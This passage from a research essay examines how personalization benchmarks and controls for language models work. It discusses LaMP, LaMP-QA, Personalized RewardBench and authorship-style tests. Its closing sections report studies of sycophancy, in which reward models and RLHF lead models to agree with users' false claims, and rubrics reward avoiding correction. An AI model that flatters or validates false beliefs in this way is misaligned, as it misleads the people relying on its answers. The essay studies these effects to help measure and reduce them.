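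Length, the biggest cause of disagreement, fits any of the three explanations in the 60 percent example. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, so they could see that the answers differed in length but not why a rater wanted the shorter one. The amount of disagreement doesn't settle the question either. Suppose four raters share the same favorite in each pair, but each picks it only 85 percent of the time, roughly what the repeat test implies for strong preferences. At least one of them would then disagree with the others on 1 − 0.85⁴ − 0.15⁴, or 48 percent, of pairs. That is more than the 39 percent in MultiPref, with no difference in taste. The two studies used different people and questions, so this doesn't show that the disagreement in MultiPref is noise, but repeated ratings are needed to rule that out.

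*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a later study of programmers, comes closer to the right design. In it, 73 experts compared pairs of working Python programs that differed in commenting, complexity, modularity or readability. Three experts judged each pair, and each expert judged about 89 or 176 pairs. In a separate survey, 25 programmers said their preferences on these points depend on company or project requirements as well as habit. The rating task didn't specify a project, so the experts had to imagine one or fall back on habit. An expert who always chose the heavily commented version might work for a firm that requires comments. A coding assistant that stored this as a personal taste would keep adding comments after the expert moved to a firm that doesn't require them.

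Mokhova and colleagues found the same problem in cases where GPT-5 and the experts disagreed. GPT-5 sometimes chose the program that is faster on average, while an expert might care about the slowest case. Which choice is right depends on what the program is for, and neither had that information.

### Does stating the context help?

If missing context causes disagreement, supplying it should reduce disagreement. Pitis and colleagues tested this in 2024 with more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one of them, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer with nutritional and historical facts is better for a nutrition class, while one about the economics is better for a business competition. Without the context, models could only guess, and they scored around 50 percent. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90 percent with a one-sentence criterion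 and 75 percent with a description of the situation. A much smaller model trained on such examples scored 98 and 96 percent.

They then wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. Given the profile, the small model predicted 80 percent of the choices. With a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices, it predicted 76 percent. A criterion therefore gave better predictions than a profile, but it applies to one request, while a profile can apply to all of a user's requests. The comparison is not exact, because the profile tests used different labels. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the examples, so they are tidier than real requests.

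Pitis and colleagues also show that a system can go wrong in two separate ways. Let Δ be how far the short answer really leads the long one in the true context c. Let Δ̂(c) be the lead the model would predict if it knew c, and Δ̂(ĉ) the lead it predicts for its guess at the context, ĉ. Then

|Δ − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

Suppose the caterer is in a hurry and the short answer's true lead is 2.5 points. The model would predict a lead of 2 if its input included the hurry, but it infers that she has time and predicts −1. The total error is 3.5 points, of which 3 come from inferring the wrong context and 0.5 would remain even with the right one. More comparisons from people in a hurry would reduce only the 0.5-point error. Asking her whether she is in a hurry could remove the 3-point error.

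Later work with real users suggests that more information about a person is not always useful context. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares answers that draw on facts and preferences from the user's own history with answers that don't. When the model was free to use these memories where relevant, users preferred the answer with them 39 percent of the time and the one without them 42 percent, and otherwise saw little difference. When the model was told to use them wherever possible, those figures were 35 and 49 percent. The researchers picked pairs in which the memories changed the answer a lot, so the figures don't describe typical requests.

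In one of their examples, a user who once asked for explanations suited to their profession now wants a general overview of a subject. The stored preference is accurate, but it belonged to the earlier request.

### When the user's wishes are in the request

A person can also turn a private preference into part of the task by stating it. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", in which people try out models informally on their own kind of work. They wrote four descriptions of programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had language models judge which of two answers would suit each programmer. The requests were either standard coding problems or the same problems rewritten to include what that programmer would want. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o.

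| | Judged for the beginner | Judged for the advanced developer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard request | 9% | 88% |
| Request rewritten for that person | 94% | 82% |

With the standard request, the result depended heavily on the user, because GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions, which suited the developer but not the beginner. When the request asked for what the beginner needed, GPT-5.1 won for both users. The beginner's preferences were the same in both rows, so the jump from 9 to 94 percent reflects GPT-5.1's ability to follow a more detailed request rather than to work out a user's tastes. Rewording the problems without adding personal details left the results almost unchanged.

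The researchers checked the judgments with six graduate students, who each compared 12 pairs of answers. The students agreed with each other 94 percent of the time on standard requests, but only 40 percent of the time on personalized ones. There were only eight personalized items, too few to prove that personalization makes quality subjective, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The students were judging on behalf of somebody else in both conditions, so that alone can't explain the drop. The personalized requests were longer and drew longer answers, and some students admitted to skimming. The students also found it hard to judge technical preferences that they didn't share or fully understand. The beginner herself might easily have said which answer she could follow.

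### Facts about a person that change the task

Some cases are borderline. Suppose a man with diabetes asks for a dessert recipe. His diabetes is a fact about him, and a system might have it in his user profile, but it affects which recipes are good for him just as it would for anyone else with diabetes. The evidence for what makes a recipe suitable comes from nutrition, not from the desserts he has picked before. If he has often picked the sweetest one, a method that learns from choices would learn that he likes sugar and miss his medical need.

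The lesson carries over to other people with diabetes and to the user's next question about food, but not to a birthday toast or a cake he bakes for his daughter's class. A dietitian could correct the recipe, but the user would have to correct the system if it was wrong about his diabetes or about who would eat the dessert. It therefore makes sense to treat this as task-level alignment with a personal fact added to the request. His dislike of coconut remains a user-level preference, because no dietitian can tell him he is wrong about it. The same reasoning applies to a medical question from a doctor, another case Pitis and colleagues mention. The doctor's training changes which explanation is useful, regardless of the tone the doctor prefers.

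A situation can also recur often enough to look like a taste. If the caterer uses the chatbot only on busy weekday mornings, her history will show that she always picks short answers, and testing her on more weekday mornings will confirm the pattern. The system will predict her choices well on those mornings but may be wrong on a quiet Sunday. Only a choice made under different conditions can show whether she likes brevity or was short of time.

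Alignment to the user can be just as hard to tell apart from alignment to the population. Suppose a religious congregation offers its members a chatbot, and one member writes that she is struggling with a loss. The chatbot could reply with a prayer because it predicts that she, like most members, would want one. It could also give the same reply because the congregation voted that it should always answer in the language of its faith. In the first case, she can correct the chatbot by saying she would rather not have a prayer. In the second, her objection would be a reason to ask for another vote or an exception.

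## Do personalization benchmarks measure personalization?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them. The congregation's chatbot could send its prayer for either of two reasons, and scoring only the reply doesn't show which. Most personalization benchmarks give a model information about the user and check whether its score rises. The score may rise because the model has inferred what this user likes, but also because the information reveals the subject of the request, shows the expected format or supplies a missing fact.

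### Predicting what a user did

Many tests of personalization use *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from records of what people wrote and chose. Each user has a profile, which contains past inputs and the outputs that the user produced or approved. The model receives a new input and part of the profile, and has to predict the user's output. In three of the seven tasks, the model predicts a choice: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which tag a person will give a movie, or how many stars go with a product review. In the other four, it writes a news headline, a paper title, an email subject line or a tweet as the user would.

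Every test case has a recorded right answer, so scoring is easy. But the score measures how well a model predicts or imitates a person, which may not be what that person wants from it. The caterer, for example, may not want to read what she would write herself. Some of the tasks also depend little on the user. A review that calls a blender useless probably has a one-star rating regardless of who wrote it.

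In the original experiments, Salemi and colleagues trained a small model to write email subject lines and measured how much its wording overlapped with the real ones. The model scored 37.9 without any profile, 47.3 with one random email from anybody's profile, and 48.6 with one random email from the user's own profile. Most of the gain came from seeing any example, and only 1.3 points came from the example being the user's own. When they used the user's most relevant email, the score rose to 58.6. They did not test the most relevant email from somebody else, so this last gain could come from whose email it was, its topic or both.

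LaMP has two train-test splits. In the user-based split, no user appears in both the training and test sets. In the time-based split, the test set contains each user's newest items, and the model may have trained on that user's older ones. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) uses the time-based split for all six of its tasks, so it tests future requests from known users but does not test new users.

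### Whose history, or which subject?

The usual check on such results is the wrong-user control, which replaces a user's history with another person's and measures the change in performance. If the score falls, researchers tend to conclude that the model was using something personal. But a random stranger's history is usually about different subjects too. Replacing the caterer's past questions with a tax lawyer's removes the evidence that she likes blunt answers, but it also removes her questions about food, invoices and staff.

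Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tried to separate the two changes. Their main task comes from an early version of LaMP, in which a model sorts news articles into 15 categories. Always guessing the most common category gives 47.6 percent accuracy. A small trained network compressed six of the user's past articles into eight vectors and passed them to Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers then changed only the history given to the trained system. They also trained another version without any history. The table gives averages over three training runs, with differences calculated before rounding.

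| History | Accuracy | Points below the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | |
| Assembled from other users' articles, with the same categories and similar text | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, in the model trained with history | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

The two rows without history differ in whether the model was trained with it. A model trained with histories comes to depend on them, so removing them at test time hurts its performance more than never having had them. That comparison suggests that history is worth 4.8 points. A developer deciding whether to store users' data wants to know how well a system could do if it had never used any, and compared with such a system, history is worth 2.3 points.

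Replacing the user's history with a random stranger's lowers the model's score by 10.1 points, to 7.9 points below that of the model trained without history. More than three quarters of the drop therefore comes from the harm done by a misleading history, and less than a quarter from losing the benefit of the right one.

Much of the penalty for using a random user's history also comes from the subjects of the articles. Romanova and colleagues reduced each history to six category labels, such as politics or sports, with no text from the articles. The model scored 76.7 percent with the user's own labels and 68.0 percent with a random user's. This 8.7-point gap is 86 percent of the gap between full histories. Compared with removing the user's own history at test time, keeping it raised the score by 9.7 points when it included the new article's category and lowered the score by 0.7 points when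 it didn't.

Someone who always writes about politics differs from someone who always writes about food, and a system may reasonably use that difference to personalize its output. But if any other politics writer's history works about as well as the user's own, the system has placed the user in a group without learning how they differ from others in it.

### Known users and new ones

All 323 test users also appeared in the full training data. To see whether this mattered, the researchers split the users into two halves, trained on one half at a time and tested on both. The table shows how many points the user's own history gained over each replacement.

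| Replacement | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| A random user's history | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| A similar user's history | 3.2 | 0.65 |
| Assembled history with the same categories | −0.1 | −0.4 |

For new users, the 95 percent interval around the 0.65-point advantage runs from −1.1 to 2.2, so the result is compatible with either a modest benefit from the user's own history or none. The ordinary wrong-user control would still have shown a drop of 7.9 points.

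Another experiment suggests why results for known users might look different. Romanova and colleagues replaced each user's history with that of one similar person, who stayed the same throughout training. The system reached 78.9 percent accuracy, almost as good as when it was trained with the right histories. When it was then given the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1 percent. A history can apparently work like a name tag, identifying a user whose answers were in the training data even if the history is someone else's. This wouldn't help with new users, whose answers weren't in that data. However, the researchers can't rule out that the model had instead learned from the content of the borrowed histories.

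These results come mainly from one news task, which LaMP has since replaced with movie tagging. The histories were short, and the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer. In a small trial on movie tagging with new users, the system scored 50.0 percent with the user's own history, 50.1 percent with a similar user's and 49.6 percent with a random user's, but it was trained only once. On four other LaMP tasks, the user's own history was hardly better than a random user's, so there was no real difference to explain.

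Those tasks may still contain something personal. In the original LaMP experiments, a model predicted citations with 53.9 percent accuracy when given a random person's paper, 59.8 percent with a random paper by the same researcher and 68.8 percent with that researcher's most relevant paper. The compression into eight vectors, or the way Romanova and colleagues trained their system, may have lost useful information. They also cite an experiment in which Bin Wu and colleagues supplied relevant items from other users' profiles, which helped on two LaMP tasks and hurt on four, where relevance alone was evidently not enough.

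### Useful records and personal records

A better control would keep the topic the same and change only the user's response. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a method called ENOUGH, which chooses records from a user's history to put in the prompt and decides when to stop adding them. Each record pairs a situation with the user's response, such as a movie description and the tag the user chose. For each record, the method looks for records from other users with a similar situation, length and relevance to the new request, without using the responses to make the match.

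Let ℓ be the average log-probability, per token, that the model gives to what the user really wrote or chose. The gain from a record d is

gain(d) = ℓ(profile with d) − ℓ(profile without d)

and the part specific to the user is

specific(d) = max(0, gain(d)) − average of max(0, gain(d′)) over the matched records d′

Suppose one of the caterer's old emails raises ℓ by 0.05, and similar emails by other caterers raise it by 0.04 on average. Only 0.01 of the gain is specific to her, and the rest comes from having any good example of a caterer's email. ENOUGH gives credit for specificity only if the whole profile beats having no profile. Without this condition, a harmful record could earn credit because the strangers' records did even more harm.

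On six LaMP tasks, the profiles that ENOUGH selected raised ℓ by 0.041. Matched records from other users raised it by 0.024, and another user's whole profile raised it by 0.005. The share of the gain that appears personal is therefore 88 percent when the comparison is another user's whole profile, but about 41 percent when it is matched records. On a combined index of task performance, where the user's own profile scores 100, matched records scored 99.1 and another user's whole profile scored 98.0.

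The 41 percent figure is specific to these tasks and may be too low. Only 87.5 percent of records had acceptable matches, and the rest could include the most unusual and most personal ones. The experiments also use the time-based split, so they don't show how well the method's choices carry over to new users.

More history isn't always better. When the researchers always supplied the five most relevant records, the result was worse than with no profile in 23.2 percent of cases. With ten records, the share rose to 31.7 percent. A benchmark that reports only the average would not show these cases.

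### Criteria that come from the question

LaMP tests whether a model can act as the user. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) was designed to test whether it can answer the user's questions. It uses posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where each post has a short title and a longer description. The model sees the title and the asker's earlier posts, but not the description. Another model turns the description into a rubric of about five points that the asker wanted an answer to cover. A judge model marks each point 0, 1 or 2, and the final score is the average mark divided by two, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

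The benchmark includes its own wrong-user control.

| Model | No profile | Random user's profile | Asker's profile | Asker's profile and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

The planner is a separate model trained on thousands of other questions and their rubrics to predict which points an asker will want covered. Salemi and Zamani report that personal context improves results by up to 39 percent. That figure compares the last column with the first for Gemma, so it includes the effect of the planner's training as well as the profile. Without the planner, Gemma's gain is 22 percent and GPT-4o-mini's is under 1 percent. The planner's results improved as the number of past posts increased from zero to ten, so the profile does contribute something.

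GPT-4o-mini scores 0.097 higher with the asker's profile than with a random one, but 0.094 of that gap comes from the random profile lowering the score. Romanova and colleagues found the same pattern in news sorting. The drop shows that unrelated posts hurt performance. Salemi and Zamani go further and treat it as confirmation that the profiles fit the individual users.

Another problem is that the rubrics can include criteria about the task rather than the user. Suppose the caterer posts the title "What is wrong with my business plan?" and explains in the description that her customers pay after sixty days. The rubric would then include the payment delay. Under the definitions used here, that is a task-level criterion, because it would apply to anyone who posted the same description. The delay is missing from the request only because the benchmark's designers removed it. A model could infer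 it from her earlier posts about late invoices without learning anything about her taste.

Salemi and Zamani tried to keep only questions whose answer depends on who is asking. They used a language model to filter out purely factual questions, then checked 500 of those that remained. But an answer can depend on the asker's situation without depending on their preferences. Human reviewers rated the rubrics 4.9 out of 5 for how well they reflected the descriptions people wrote, but those people may not want the same things from their next answer.

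Researchers continue to train on these rubrics and describe the work as personalization. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) runs all its experiments on LaMP-QA. A method can do well on this benchmark by learning what people who ask about a given problem usually need, which is a real ability but mostly a matter of task-level alignment.

### Personalized RewardBench

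*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rubrics to test reward models. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each of the 2,830 test questions from LaMP-QA, one question per user. The prompt for the chosen answer listed the rubric's points as things the user expected, while the prompt for the rejected answer listed them as things to avoid. Both prompts included the user's past posts. A reward model passes a test case if it scores the chosen answer higher.

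In the main results, the reward models received the question and the answers but nothing about the user. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, was right on 72.4 percent of arts questions, 75.9 percent of lifestyle questions and 75.5 percent of society questions. When it also received the user's profile and the rubric, its accuracy rose to 98 to 99 percent.

Ma and colleagues say that a model that knows nothing about the user can still beat chance because personal wishes partly overlap with what everyone wants, such as clear structure and practical advice. They attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to "genuinely personal preferences", which a model can't recover from the text alone. They therefore argue that reward models have a lot to learn about individuals.

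The gap could also arise because Gemini used the rubric to write both answers, following it in the chosen one and avoiding it in the rejected one. Any judge given the rubric should find the right answer, just as an examiner with the answer key can mark a chemistry test almost perfectly. That shows that the labels are consistent, but not that the rubric reflects anyone's personal taste. The 20-point gap may largely measure what a model doesn't know about this question.

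Ma and colleagues' own example supports this second explanation. A doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The chosen answer recommends talking honestly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer gives advice about the research and never mentions the supervisor. Almost anyone asking that question would want to hear whether to tell the supervisor. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion resembles ordinary professional etiquette, and offer the case as an example of the overlap.

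Human ratings of the answers also fit this explanation. Reviewers scored every answer from 1 to 5.

| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

Each range covers the three subject areas. The large difference is in the last row, as the designers intended. But the rejected answers also score 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A reward model could use that difference without any information about what the user prefers. The reviewers may have marked the rejected answers down because they knew the rubric, in which case the difference is weaker evidence about general quality.

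Ma and colleagues tested whether style alone gives away the chosen answer. A simple classifier, given only how often each answer used common words like "the" and "of", picked the chosen answer 61 to 65 percent of the time. They take this as evidence that style can't explain the results, though several of the reward models scored in the same range. More convincingly, rewriting all the answers in different words changed six reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points. So the models respond mostly to content, but these tests don't show whether they favor content that fits the person or content that fits the question.

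### Do the profiles help?

If the missing 20 points reflected personal preferences, a user's past posts should help to recover them. But adding those posts to the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. A planner that first turned the posts into a predicted rubric recovered the lost accuracy, and often raised it above the level reached without the posts.

The researchers also trained five personal reward-modeling methods on other data. With an 8-billion-parameter model, adding a summary of the user's history improved 12 of 15 results, by up to 7.4 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it improved 5 and worsened 10. The best result overall, 71.2 percent on lifestyle questions, came from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model without the summary. The comparison between results with and without the summary isn't entirely clean, because the Bradley–Terry and SynthesizeMe versions labeled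 "without profile" still received some other information about the user.

General reward models aren't trained to use a person's old posts, so their failure doesn't prove that the posts contain nothing useful. When a profile helps, it may do so by supplying facts. The student's earlier posts, for example, mention the supervisor, the three disciplines involved and a loss of interest in the work, all of which bear directly on the new question.

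Ma and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts how well a reward model can improve a policy. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and policy improvement was 0.26 when the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when they were used to train the policy. Both correlations were higher than the older benchmark's, but they were calculated from six reward models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark scores ranked second in both tests. Ma and colleagues measured policy improvement with the benchmark's own rubrics, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the rubrics were personal.

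### A control that would decide it

Two experiments could settle what the rubrics contain. In the first, researchers would find two people who asked nearly the same question, then have the judge evaluate the first person's pair of answers with the second person's rubric. In the second, they would keep the rubric's author the same but give the planner past posts from someone else who had written about the same subjects.

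| Another asker's rubric | The user's own history | What the rubric reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Works as well as the user's | No better than a matched stranger's | What the question requires |
| Works much worse | Better than a matched stranger's | Something lasting about the person |
| Works much worse | No better than a matched stranger's | What this person needed on this occasion |

A claim of user-level alignment requires the pattern in the middle row, though even then what lasts could be a fact about the user, such as an allergy, rather than a taste. In the last row, the right response is to ask the user for details, and a longer history wouldn't help.

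Changing the answer pairs would also remove the difference in general quality. Researchers could take two people who asked the same question but wanted different things, and have a model write the best answer for each. The two answers would form one pair that appears twice in the test, once for each person, with the labels reversed. A judge that ignores the user gives the same verdict both times, so it is right exactly once and scores 50 percent. Any score above that has to come from information about the user.

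### Choices that people really made

Ryan and colleagues built a similarly named benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from choices that 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants made for themselves, rather than from invented labels. They included only users with at least five comparisons, and only comparisons where GPT-4o-mini rated the request as one where personal taste could matter and five judge models disagreed strongly about which answer was better. Half of the users are in the test set and never appear in training.

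The choices come from the users themselves, which is the evidence a user-level claim needs. But the third filter makes the scores hard to interpret. Judges may disagree about a pair because people's tastes differ, or because the two answers are almost equally good and the user's choice was nearly random. Without personal information, language models predicted the choices with 52 to 57 percent accuracy. Users weren't asked to choose again, so we don't know how much higher a perfect model could score.

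In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues used cases where an individual's choice went against the community's to identify six factors for judging personalized answers. They also built a benchmark with 1,985 user profiles. Such cases help separate the user's preferences from the population's, because a system that always predicts the majority choice gets them wrong.

Choices that go against the majority are also more likely to be slips, in which people pick the answer they don't usually prefer. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer answer A, 10 percent prefer B, and everyone picks their own favorite 80 percent of the time, the rate implied by the small repeat test on ChatGPT histories. Then 18 percent of all choices would be A's supporters picking B, and 8 percent would be B's supporters picking B. About 69 percent of the choices for B would come from people who usually prefer A. A benchmark built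 on disagreement therefore needs repeated choices even more than an ordinary one does.

### Three measures of one person's style

For writing in a user's own voice, the measure itself may be the problem. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026), a language model wrote 1,000 blog posts imitating 50 bloggers, using three personalization methods and an unpersonalized baseline. Sawant scored each post in three ways. LUAR, a model trained to recognize whether two texts share an author, compared the post with the blogger's real posts. A judge model checked the post for five style traits that the judge had listed for that blogger. The third measure compared how often the generated and real posts used common function words.

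If all three metrics measured personal style, posts that scored high on one should tend to score high on the others. But the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.07, so the scores were almost unrelated. A method that first writes a description of the blogger's style and then follows it clearly did best on the judge's traits, with 54 percent of them present compared with 38 percent without personalization. LUAR scores differed little between the methods.

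Real posts by the same bloggers had only 43 percent of the traits, fewer than the best imitation, so the test is measuring something other than the bloggers' style. The imitation method and the judge both used a language model to list each blogger's obvious traits, so the method was optimizing for nearly the same list used to grade it. The judge model's list also changed between runs, and two versions for the same blogger had little in common.

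LUAR passed this check. Its average similarity score was 0.76 for real posts by the same person and 0.63 for real posts by different people. The generated posts scored between 0.48 and 0.51, so they were less like the target blogger's writing than a random human blogger's posts were. Part of that gap could be a general difference between human and machine writing. Sawant responds that LUAR could still identify which blogger a generated post was imitating, with a score of 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the prompts described what each blogger had written about, so some of that success may again come from the subject matter.

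Prompts can also reveal a blogger's style. The judge attributed 50 percent of the unpersonalized posts to the right blogger when the prompt included the first sentence of the real post, compared with 22 percent when it included only a neutral summary. These results cover only English blogs and methods that work through the prompt. Training a model on one person's writing might produce better imitations. Sawant also didn't ask human readers which imitations they found convincing.

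### Controls for each claim

A benchmark for task-level alignment should show that the score follows the request and stays the same when the person changes. It needs:

- requests that contain everything a competent person would need to answer them
- criteria that people competent in the task have written or checked
- pairs of answers that match in tone and length but differ in one requirement, like the two warm replies to the caterer, one of which misses the overdraft
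- a wrong-user control in which the correct verdict stays the same, since the overdraft is there whoever asks
- a wrong-rubric control, which grades the answers by criteria from another request. If feedback on a business plan scores as well by the criteria for a birthday toast, the judge is rewarding general polish.

For user-level alignment, the score has to depend on this person in particular, and on something that lasts beyond one request. That takes more controls:

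- the user's own choices, repeated on another day and spread over different kinds of request
- a comparison model trained without any user information
- histories from similar users, matched for subject and format, in addition to random ones
- separate results for users who were not in the training data
- the majority's choice as a baseline, with separate results for cases where the user disagrees with it
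- for style, a check that the user's own writing scores higher than imitations and other people's writing

A benchmark for population-level alignment should include:

- a sample of the stated population, with some members kept out of training
- a counting rule that the researchers fix before they see the results
- results for each subgroup, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total
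- a reweighting test, in which the researchers change the mix of groups and check that the model's answers move by the amount the rule predicts
- a wrong-population control, which compares the model with a different population's answers to the same questions. If it matches both equally well, it may be giving a default answer that has little to do with either.

Some of these controls need little computing. Romanova and colleagues recorded about 23 hours on a single graphics processor for the training and testing in their revised study. Repeat choices from real users are harder to collect, because the same people have to come back.

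## How does sycophancy arise in each of the three?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the case calls for correction or qualification. Suppose the caterer tells a chatbot that her customers pay after sixty days, that she likes short answers and that her plan never runs out of money. The chatbot should accept the first statement because it is true and the second because it is up to her. Only agreeing with the third would be sycophantic. Whether agreement is sycophantic depends on the facts, so sycophancy is a failure by the standard of the task, even when a pool of raters or a user profile caused it. Developers therefore can't detect it just by asking whether users liked the answers.

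Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a grader around this distinction at Meta. A language model first labels each claim in the user's message, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader flags unwarranted agreement when the answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. It also flags answers that push back against a sound claim.

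Three of the researchers labeled 299 answers, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92 percent of them. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged unwarranted agreement where the majority did not, so its absolute rates are probably too high. Comparisons between two conditions should be less affected, since both share the same bias.

The Meta team used the grader to study three possible sources of sycophancy: human preference data, the rubrics that automated judges use, and user profiles. These correspond roughly to the population, the task and the user.

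### Do raters reward agreement?

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people like being told they are right, so models trained on their choices learn to agree. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded about 42,000 examples from HH, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and compared the answers people preferred with those they rejected.

| | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
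|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both are equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer is less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in agreeableness, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap in unwarranted agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in unwarranted pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Raters lean towards agreeable answers, but much of this is warranted. A rater who rejects an answer because it "corrects" a true statement is rewarding accuracy. When the user made a true factual claim, the gap in agreeableness was 14.5 points in HH and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. The last two rows also suggest that Chatbot Arena's voters dislike wrongful correction more than they like wrongful agreement.

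Some categories are worse than the averages. On false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, a wider margin than on true factual claims. The gap was 3.4 points in HH and 2.3 points in the other direction in Community Alignment. Among Community Alignment's US raters, the gap was larger for false factual claims (10.1 points) than for true ones (3.4), although the first figure comes from only 375 comparisons. The overall direction in all three datasets was the same with two other grading models, but the three graders often disagreed about individual answers, so the figures for small categories are less reliable than the totals.

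### How a small tilt grows in training

A small preference for agreement in the data can still produce a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the change from the formula for the best policy given earlier, which weights each answer by exp(R/β). Take a request that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Training then changes that share by

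p · (1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of exp(R/β) over agreeing answers, m_correct is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases whenever m_agree is larger than m_correct.

Suppose the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time when the caterer says her plan never runs out of money, and 55 percent of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for agreeing is then higher than the reward for correcting by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 20 to 65 percent. A model that began at 1 percent would reach only 7 percent. A model that is already sure of the answer changes less because of the factor p(1 − p).

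Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions.

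They then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Optimizing harder, by choosing from more answers, made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic where it favored correction. The reward favored the truth on most questions, even though each one contained a mistake the model could endorse.

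### How far do the two papers conflict?

The Meta team conclude that their audit weakens the claim that preference data teaches models to flatter. Shapira and colleagues call sycophancy a feature of people's preferences that training amplifies. The two sets of measurements are compatible, although the conclusions sound opposed. The audit covers ordinary conversations, many of which contain true claims, while every question in Shapira and colleagues' study contains a false claim. If the reward favors agreement on a third of false beliefs and correction on the rest, the average over a whole dataset can easily be close to zero.

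The audit also counts wins, but the direction of the reward depends on how decisive those wins are. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections 60 percent of the time, but the tenth correction beats it 99 percent of the time. The agreeing answer then wins 54 percent of comparisons. Its average lead is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09 points, so the reward favors correction on average. A count of wins can therefore give the wrong direction, though the two measures probably agree in most data.

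The two studies differ over the cause, and neither settles it. Shapira and colleagues measured reward models, not raters, and a reward model may score a wrong answer higher simply because it can't identify the right one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined people's choices but didn't train a model on them. They also suggest a possibility that would reconcile the two accounts. If a dataset contains many true claims, raters will be right to reward agreement with them, but a model trained on those ratings may learn to agree with false claims too. One could test this by training a reward model on each of the three datasets and comparing how the models score answers to the same false-belief questions.

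Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the request judges the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater may not. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, it is a problem for user-level alignment, which depends on this kind of data. The caterer's choices are the best evidence that she likes blunt answers, but we can't rely on them to judge whether her plan is sound.

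### Rubrics that ask for support

Criteria can reward sycophancy without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also used an opposite rubric for each value, which rewarded qualities such as honest criticism and a willingness to disagree. They then used GRPO and an AI judge to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each rubric separately.

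To test the trained models, they built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages that each tempt a model to accept a doubtful claim. A language model wrote each message for one of 953 invented people and chose a detail about that person that would make disagreement awkward. In one message, a high school student has built a college essay around a statistic about student housing and mental health. The deadline is three days away, and the evidence doesn't support the statistic.

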